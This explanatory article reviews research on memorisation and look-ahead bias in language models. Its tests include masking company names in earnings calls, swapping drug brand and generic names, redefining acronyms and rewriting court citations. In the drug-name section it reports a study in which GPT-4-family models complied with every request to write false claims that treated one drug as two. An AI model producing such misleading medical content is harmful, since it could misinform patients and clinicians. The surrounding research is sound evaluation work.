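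| Original → masked by the program | Downgrades | Share price movements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.6 → 23.2 | 13.2 → 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 23.7 → 23.3 | 13.1 → 10.8 |
| o3-mini | 26.0 → 22.9 | 12.5 → 11.8 |

Masking weakened the prediction in all six cases. The 2025 version concluded that larger models lose more, but the later downgrade results don't support this. GPT-4o lost the most of the three models on share prices but the least on downgrades.

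When Wu and colleagues combined the masked ratings with the original ones, the masked ratings still added some information about share prices, so the assumption about u fails here. One possible reason is that each rating contains some random error, so two together are more accurate than one. Rating the original text twice might have the same effect.

The original calls also predicted later share price volatility, investment, sales growth and growth in value added better than the masked calls did. For investment and the two growth measures, the masked scores again contained predictive information that the original scores lacked.

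Masking weakened the link between ratings and share prices much less for news headlines than for calls, even though names and numbers make up 38 per cent of the text in headlines and only 19 per cent in calls. Across 52,716 headlines, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating was associated with a share price movement of 0.439 percentage points with the original text and 0.432 with the masked text. A headline such as "FIRM_1 raises its profit forecast" is good news whoever FIRM_1 is, while judging an hour of discussion about debts and margins probably takes more context.

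### Measuring the loss in one document

The anonymisation gap measures how much masking changed the reading of a single document:

> gap = | A/ρ − R |

Dividing A by ρ corrects for the average weakening, so the gap measures only how far a document departs from that average. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and two calls both have an original score of 1. If the first has a masked score of 0.8, its gap is |0.8/0.8 − 1| = 0. If masking turns the second from a high-risk call into a fairly low-risk one, with a score of −0.4, its gap is |−0.4/0.8 − 1| = 1.5.

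Measuring the gap requires no outcome data. A researcher can score a collection of documents in their original and masked forms, then read the ones with the largest gaps to see what the masking removed.

If the gap reflects information loss, masked scores should predict less well where the gap is large. In the formula, a gap of 1 halves the slope compared with a gap of 0. Wu and colleagues found that when the gap rose by one standard deviation, the link between masked scores and downgrades weakened by about 37 per cent for the program's masking and 24 per cent for entity neutering. This is partly to be expected, because a masked score that differs greatly from a better predictor will usually predict less well.

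The gap also doesn't show which of the two scores is distorted. If a document is from before the model's training cutoff, the original score may be distorted because the model remembers what happened to the company. The gap therefore shows only that the scores disagree, unless the document is from after the cutoff, when it measures information loss.

### Comparing calls from before and after the cutoff

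To test for memorisation directly, Wu and colleagues added calls from November 2022 to October 2023, before the cutoff, and kept only companies with calls in both periods. If the model had learned about later downgrades in training, its scores should predict downgrades better in the earlier period.

Their reasoning starts from ε, the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from the call. A model with look-ahead bias has some knowledge of it:

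> score before the cutoff = honest score + γ × ε

γ (gamma) is 0 if the model uses no memory of the outcome, and larger if it uses more. In standardised units, suppose an honest score has a slope of 0.30, which leaves 91 per cent of the variance unpredictable. If γ is 0.2, the slope before the cutoff rises to (0.30 + 0.2 × 0.91) / (1 + 0.2² × 0.91) = 0.47. Even modest contamination could therefore make a large difference.

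The comparison assumes that, apart from memory, the relationship between scores and outcomes is the same in both periods, and so is the amount of unpredictable variation. It also assumes that the cutoff date is correct and that the earlier outcomes were available for the model to learn. The last assumption is a problem for a twelve-month forecast, because the outcome of a call from September 2023 was not settled until September 2024, long after the cutoff. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with downgrades within three months.

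They found no increase before the cutoff. The slope for the original calls was 0.5 points lower in the earlier period with the twelve-month forecast and 0.6 points lower with the three-month one. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the test is not very sensitive. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −3.7 to +2.7 points for the twelve-month difference, and the slope after the cutoff is only 6.1. Look-ahead bias could therefore have raised the slope by more than a third without the test detecting it.

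In the same comparison for share prices, the slope was significantly lower before the cutoff, which should not happen with or without look-ahead bias. The relationship between the calls and share prices had probably changed for some other reason. The 2025 version interpreted its share price results as a sign that look-ahead bias played a limited role. The revised version treats the comparison as uninformative for share prices and relies on the downgrades instead. But a similar change could have affected the downgrades and hidden some look-ahead bias.

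Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, also found lookahead bias when models predicted companies' risk factors from their earnings calls. They tested for it using events that should have been unpredictable at the time. Gao and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in recall strengthened the link between forecast and actual investment by about 12 per cent.

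Their figures also show why an average over many companies might miss it. Llama 3.3 70B had a recall score above 0.5 for only 2.1 per cent of about 107,000 company quarters. One of these was Amazon in the third quarter of 2020. Given only the name and the quarter, the model assigned a probability of about 97 per cent to the correct answer, that investment had risen. If memory is concentrated in a few famous cases like this, it can badly distort their forecasts while barely changing the average.

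Another approach is to compare models with different cutoffs on the same texts. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 claims as true or false without any evidence. After masking, the share of true claims that it accepted fell from 42 to 13 per cent. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 67.8 per cent, because most of the claims were false and the model now rejected nearly all claims. In the same test, the results of a model with a cutoff before the events moved in the opposite direction.

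This control supports their conclusion that Qwen had memorised outcomes, although two models can differ in more than their training dates. Without the control, the drop would show very little, because masking can also make a text impossible to judge. For example, the masking program mistook COVID-19 for a person, so the true claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19 became "[GPE_1] has developed a new vaccine to fight [PERSON_1]", which nobody could judge however much they knew about the pandemic.

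### The difference as an upper limit on look-ahead bias

Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference in predictive power between original and neutered texts as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. Information loss can make this limit far too high to be useful, though still valid. In the downgrade test with entity neutering, the difference was still 1.2 points after the cutoff, when there should be almost no look-ahead bias. A researcher with only older calls might have attributed the whole difference to memorisation. The distraction effect that Glasserman and Lin describe is a more serious problem, because it can make the limit too low.

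A better estimate would subtract the difference after the cutoff from the difference before it. In the downgrade test, using only companies with calls in both periods, the difference for entity neutering was about 1.6 points before the cutoff and 1.1 after it. That leaves about 0.5 points for look-ahead bias, which is too small to distinguish from zero given the uncertainty in the slopes. Subtracting in this way cancels out any change that affects both versions of the text equally, but it still assumes that masking removes as much useful information in one period as in the other.

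Engelberg and colleagues argue that neutering preserves meaning, since the original and neutered versions of their news articles usually received the same rating. An earlier or alternative summary on co-author Manela's website reports 90 per cent agreement in a sample of one million articles. According to the abstract of a talk at the Universidad de Chile by Mullins, another co-author, the method also works on earnings calls and on the sections of annual reports in which managers discuss results.

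The two groups' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Most of Engelberg and colleagues' evidence comes from news, and Wu and colleagues also found that masking headlines hurt performance very little. Agreement on whether an article is good or bad news is also a looser standard than agreement on the probability of a downgrade, because two scores can both be positive or both be negative and still differ enough to affect the forecast.

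Wu and colleagues' results come from American companies, a period of about two years and three OpenAI models that newer ones have replaced. Current models know more about individual companies, so they may lose more when names are masked. But they may be better at working out the missing context from the rest of the call. The loss therefore has to be measured again for each model and task, preferably on texts from after the model's training cutoff.

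Manela has also worked on models trained only on text from before a given date. Researchers don't have to mask names and numbers for these models, because the training text predates the outcomes. He and his co-authors compared news-based trading using these models with trading using ordinary ones, and estimated that look-ahead bias was modest. The disadvantage is that researchers have to train such models specially and can't use the most capable model available.

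## Drug names, technical acronyms and court citations

Masking a company's name also removes what a careful reader would know about the company. For some specialist terms, researchers can try to avoid this loss by substituting another name the field already uses for the same thing. Ibuprofen and Advil are the same drug, so an exam question about one should have the same answer when it names the other.

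The same acronym can stand for several things, and a model may default to the meaning that was most common in its training data. Court citations are more like company names, since each identifies a particular case that may be described in the training data.

| Term | Example of a change | What stays the same | What a changed answer may indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name | Ibuprofen becomes Advil | The drug and the right answer | The model's knowledge depends on the name it sees |
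| Acronym | TCP receives a new definition | The letters | The model follows the definition in the text |
| Court citation | *Harmon v. OKI Systems* becomes *Taylor v. XYZ Corp.* | The legal argument | The model relied on the name of the case |

### Examination questions with brand names

A drug's generic name identifies its active substance, while a brand name belongs to a particular manufacturer's product. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the RABBITS dataset to test whether models answer equally well with either name.

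The drug names came from RxNorm, an American drug vocabulary that links 2,271 generic names to 6,961 brand names. Physicians and other expert annotators narrowed these to one brand name for each generic name. A program then swapped the names in the questions and answer options of two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians read the results and removed questions in which the swap had introduced an error or ambiguity, leaving 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

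When Gallifant and colleagues replaced generic drug names with brand names, accuracy fell by 1 to 10 per cent, with an average drop of 4 per cent. Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6 to 69.7 per cent. Every open model with at least 7 billion parameters did worse, while the commercial models lost less accuracy. Yet when asked directly which brand name goes with which generic name, the larger models chose correctly more than 97 per cent of the time.

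Replacing a drug's generic name with its brand name differs from anonymisation because the meaning should stay the same. A reader who knows the brand name loses no information, so if the model changes its answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Longpre and colleagues used the same idea when they changed Saint Peter to Simon Peter.

The swap tests whether the model can reach its stored knowledge from either drug name, or whether its success depends on wording it saw in training. It doesn't test whether the model uses stored knowledge, because medical examinations require that knowledge whichever name the question uses.

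### Whether the models had memorised the questions

Gallifant and colleagues suspected memorisation, so they searched Dolma, a public collection of 3.1 trillion tokens of training text, for eight-token sequences from the examination questions. By this measure, Dolma overlapped with 99.21 per cent of the MedQA test questions and 34.13 per cent of those from MedMCQA.

The overlap suggests that models could have learned many of the questions, or very similar texts. But eight tokens is a short match, and medical questions share many stock phrases. MedQA's long case histories are also more likely to contain a match than MedMCQA's mostly short questions.

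The results don't fit the simplest account of memorisation either. If the swap lowered accuracy by disturbing memorised wording, the drop should have been larger on MedQA, where the overlap was larger, but it was larger on MedMCQA. Gallifant and colleagues think the difference in overlap probably explains this, which would make sense if a model that has seen a question many times still recognises it with one name changed. In that case, though, a small drop could mean that the model had memorised the question either thoroughly or not at all.

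OLMo 1.7 7B allowed a more direct check, because its developers had trained it only on Dolma. It scored 31.22 per cent on MedQA both before and after the swap, while its score on MedMCQA fell from 40.90 to 37.93 per cent, a loss of about ten questions. It got fewer than a third of the MedQA questions right, so it had evidently not memorised most of the answers, even though nearly all the questions overlap with its training text.

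### Rarer names and missing clues

Brand names may be harder for the models. Gallifant and colleagues found that generic names were more common in four public collections of training text, so a model has usually been trained on less text that uses a drug's brand name. It may match the two names when asked directly but fail to apply everything it learned about the drug under one name to a question that uses the other.

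Replacing brand names with generic ones could help separate the two explanations. Accuracy should fall if the model memorised the original wording, but rise if the problem is that brand names are rare. Gallifant and colleagues did not report results for this swap because RABBITS contains only 29 such replacements, compared with 1,442 from generic to brand.

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) gives an example of how little a model may know about a rare brand. GPT-5 was asked whether the Orange Book, the official American list of approved drugs, includes Prednisone Intensol as a brand of prednisone. It answered no, although the product is on the list and has "prednisone" in its name.

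A model that can match two names for the same thing may still write as if they meant different things. In *When helpfulness backfires*, a study from October 2025, the models could match brand and generic drug names almost perfectly. But when researchers asked for false claims that treated the two names as different drugs, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied in all 50 cases. This may be due more to a strong tendency to follow instructions than to the names themselves.

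Many generic names also have a standard ending that brand names often lack and that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names with real endings, such as "dimicillin". The ten models they tested were more likely to treat these names as real drugs of the matching class than they were to do so for wholly invented names such as "dimiglimto".

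Mo and colleagues took 653 real drug names and replaced the beginning, the ending or both with invented syllables. They compared the probabilities a model gave the right definition to estimate which part of the name it relied on. Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending for 206 drugs and on the whole name for 157. For another 250, the real name gave no reliable advantage over an invented one. OLMo 3 7B relied somewhat more on the ending when a drug was rarer in its training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.21) and close to zero in a second task.

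The name ibuprofen ends in "-profen", like the names of related painkillers such as ketoprofen. Changing it to Advil keeps the drug the same but removes this clue to its class. A swap that preserves the meaning for a pharmacist can therefore still leave a model with less information.

Brand names also suggest a different kind of speaker. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 35.3 per cent of the answers written for patients that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline used its brand name, Zoloft, compared with 16.5 per cent of those written for clinicians. A brand name may look slightly out of place in a formal examination question.

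### Later tests with drug names

RABBITS tested models from 2024 or earlier. *TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the swap with 3,168 new questions about drugs that American regulators approved in 2024, so the models were less likely to have seen the material. GPT-4o answered 76.4 per cent correctly with the original names and 77.3 per cent with generic names. With brand names, no model without access to outside tools scored above 73.0 per cent. The reported variance of GPT-4o's three scores implies that it got about 70 per cent with brand names.

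The examination questions were new, so memorisation can hardly explain this gap, but the rarity of some brand names in training text can. Scientists often write about a drug under its generic name for years before a manufacturer starts selling it under a brand name. Training text up to 2023 could contain many mentions of donanemab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and almost none of Kisunla, its brand name since 2024.

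Looking up the drug removed the gap between brand and generic names. TxAgent, a small model that searches official drug labels and other databases before it answers, scored 93.6 per cent with brand names and 93.7 per cent with generic ones.

In another version, the researchers replaced the drug's name with a description of its uses and effects. GPT-4o answered 85.9 per cent of these 626 questions correctly but identified the drug in only 55.8 per cent. So a right answer doesn't show that the model knew which drug the question was about.

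In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried both placeholders and synonyms on a different task, predicting whether two drugs interact. They trained a Llama model with one billion parameters, then tested it on drugs whose interactions it had not seen in that training. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a pair with a recorded interaction above a pair without one.

Replacing the drug names with placeholders lowered the AUC by 1.7 percentage points overall. The loss was 3.4 to 4.4 points when the supplied facts showed no suitable enzyme, transporter or target linking the drugs. When they did show one, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.5. The model apparently relied on the names mainly when the prompt gave little other useful information. Liang and colleagues describe the change as "modest" when synonyms replaced the names, which fits the idea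 that the model can often recognise a drug under another name.

None of these substitution tests included the strongest models of late 2026. Those models were probably trained on more text about rare brands, so their performance may drop less.

### Acronyms with one dominant meaning

An acronym often has several established meanings. *Automated Extraction of Acronym-Expansion Pairs from Scientific Papers* (Ali, Haileyesus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TCP, which means Transmission Control Protocol in computer networking and tool center point in robotics. The paper also cites a study of millions of scientific titles and abstracts, in which more than 94 per cent of all possible three-letter combinations had appeared as acronyms.

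If one meaning of a term is much more common in training text, a model can choose it over the one the writer intended. Suppose TCP refers to the network protocol in 95 of 100 training texts and to the robotics term in the other five. A new passage contains clues that are ten times as likely in a text about robotics as in one about networks. In a rough model, these clues change the odds from 95:5 to 95:50, so the network protocol is still the more probable reading, although the passage points towards robotics.

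Giving a model a list of possible meanings for an acronym narrows its choice. Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues (2025), in *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation*, used such lists in a competition based on documents from SNCF, the French national railway. Each of the 519 test examples contained an acronym in a short passage and a list of candidate meanings. Lists in the training examples had between 2 and 13 candidates. In 13.8 per cent of the training examples, none of the candidates was right, so a system also had to be able to reject them all.

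Their system added meanings from railway glossaries to the prompt. If the acronym had appeared in the training examples, the prompt also included up to six similar passages with their answers. If it was new and some of the candidates looked alike, the model received stricter instructions to match the technical context. Finally, the system combined several models' answers.

The competition scored the answers with F1, which combines precision, the share of the chosen meanings that were right, with recall, the share of the right meanings that the system chose:

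> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard instructions | 0.857 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strict instructions | 0.837 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions chosen for each acronym | 0.894 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, instructions chosen for each acronym | 0.885 |
| Several models combined | 0.907 |

The combined system won the competition. But every team received the candidate meanings, and Hribach and colleagues did not test their system without the candidates or the glossary. The scores show that models can choose well from a list, but they don't measure how much the list helped. The paper attributes some errors to a bias toward frequent meanings but does not count those errors.

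One of the paper's prompts is about "EP", which has 11 candidate meanings, including a public inquiry, a public body, a project team and *embranchement particulier* (a private railway siding). Hribach and colleagues warn that unbalanced examples encourage a model to choose the dominant meaning, but the siding is the answer in five of this prompt's six examples. A model could learn from them to give that answer every time, which would make the siding the new dominant meaning.

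In the sixth example, the passage spells out "EP embranchement particulier", but the answer key marks every candidate as wrong, including that one. This looks like a labelling error. If the test set contains similar errors, some answers that lowered the F1 score may have been right.

### One passage in three versions

A small test can show whether a familiar meaning displaces a definition in the text. The following passages and results are an illustration, not a published experiment:

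> **Familiar acronym, no definition:** The TCP failed on Monday, and the crew replaced it on Thursday.
>
> **Familiar acronym, unusual definition:** In this report, a TCP is a wooden platform beside the track. The TCP failed on Monday, and the crew replaced it on Thursday.
>
> **Unused letters, same definition:** In this report, a TQXVK is a wooden platform beside the track. The TQXVK failed on Monday, and the crew replaced it on Thursday.

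The question is whether rot could have caused the failure, and the model can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". It has to apply the definition, not just copy it. The right answers are "cannot tell" for the first passage and "yes" for the other two. A model that interprets the term as the network protocol would answer "no".

| TCP, no definition | TCP, defined | TQXVK, defined | Likely explanation |
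|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell | Yes | Yes | The model follows the text |
| No | Yes | Yes | It fills the gap from stored knowledge but accepts a definition |
| No | No | Yes | The familiar meaning displaces the definition |
| No | No | No | It has trouble applying the definition or understanding the question |
| Cannot tell | Yes | Cannot tell | The strange letters confuse it |

Researchers need the third passage to interpret the second, because without it they could not tell a model that keeps interpreting the acronym as the network protocol from one that handles definitions badly in general. The definition is a description rather than a phrase with the initials T, C and P, because such a phrase would fit one acronym better than the other.

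One set of passages proves little, so a real test would need many acronyms, several definitions and repeated answers. The sentences after the definition should also fit both meanings equally well. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a model's predictions depended on both the new definition and how a later sentence used the word.

### Familiar words with local definitions

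The closest published test uses words instead of acronyms. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) wrote questions about an imaginary trading desk and an imaginary restaurant group. The terms were common words with their usual meaning, common words with a new meaning, or invented words. The models first answered without seeing the definitions.

| Per cent wrong without the definition | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
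|---|---|---|
| Common words with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented words | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common words with their usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

The redefined common words were harder than the invented ones, so rarity alone does not explain the errors. The result suggests that a familiar but wrong meaning causes more errors than no meaning.

Repeating the questions did not reliably reveal the problem. DeepSeek got 229 of the full set of 761 questions wrong, and for 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Its stated confidence was no better at revealing the problem on the redefined words. A model that consistently chooses the dominant meaning can look certain even when it lacks the definition it needs.

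Supplying the original definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 69.9 to 96.6 per cent. When the model wrote its own definition from stored knowledge, accuracy rose only to 70.8 per cent, because these definitions corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

In a separate set of 1,244 questions written by people, the prompt explicitly gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0 per cent, so they would probably also accept a new definition of an acronym. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it only 63.0 per cent of the time. The usual meaning may have displaced the new one, but the model may also have found the task difficult in general, because there was no matching version of the questions with a word that had no usual meaning to rule this out.

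The problem also occurs in real documents. One contract defined "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list, and another clause required a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered a question about a similar name not on the list, then answered correctly once it saw the definition. Across the contracts, supplying the definition corrected only about half of the errors. Some answers may depend on other clauses, and the answer key may contain mistakes because a model wrote it.

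### Court opinions with invented citations

American judges often cite an earlier case and add a short note in brackets about its holding, the legal rule that the court established or applied. In CaseHOLD, a legal benchmark, the model reads a passage from a court opinion with one such note removed and picks the missing holding from five options. Court opinions are public, so a model may have seen the complete passage in training, or may remember the cited case from its name.

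Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested GPT-4o on 5,314 of these questions, then used GPT-4o mini to replace the citations and ran the test again. Arvin instructed GPT-4o mini to replace case names consistently, change the numbers and courts in each citation, and keep the legal reasoning intact. In one passage, *In re Allstate* became *In re Nationwide*. Rewriting a typical passage took 91 single-character edits, about 10 per cent of its length.

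The macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five answer positions, A to E, fell from 0.744 to 0.728. GPT-4o gave the same answer to both versions of a question 88 per cent of the time.

Arvin reasons that if GPT-4o had been recalling holdings from the names of cases, removing those names should have lowered its score much more than it did. The passage alone can also be enough to answer a question. In one question, the text before the gap discusses the Coast Guard's power to search ships, and only one of the five holdings mentions searches on the high seas. All eight models that Arvin tested chose that holding.

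Arvin takes the small drop as some evidence against memorisation but calls it "not conclusive". About 90 per cent of each passage was unchanged, including the legal argument and the statute numbers, so a model could still recognise the text from its wording, as with a renamed novel. Arvin did not include a recognition check.

The average may also hide many individual changes. If 12 per cent of the answers changed, that is about 640 answers, but a fall of 1.6 points is a net loss of only about 85 right ones. Most of the changes must therefore have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Memory could matter for some famous cases and still have little effect on the overall score.

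On the other hand, the small drop need not come from lost memory. Some of the invented citations are implausible. One assigns a 2001 federal appeals court decision to "P.2d", a series that published state court decisions. Such errors might lower the score of a model that has learned how citations work. Changing the court and year can also remove legitimate clues about which law applied. Repeating the test on opinions published after the model's knowledge cutoff would show how much of the 1.6-point drop comes from the rewriting itself.
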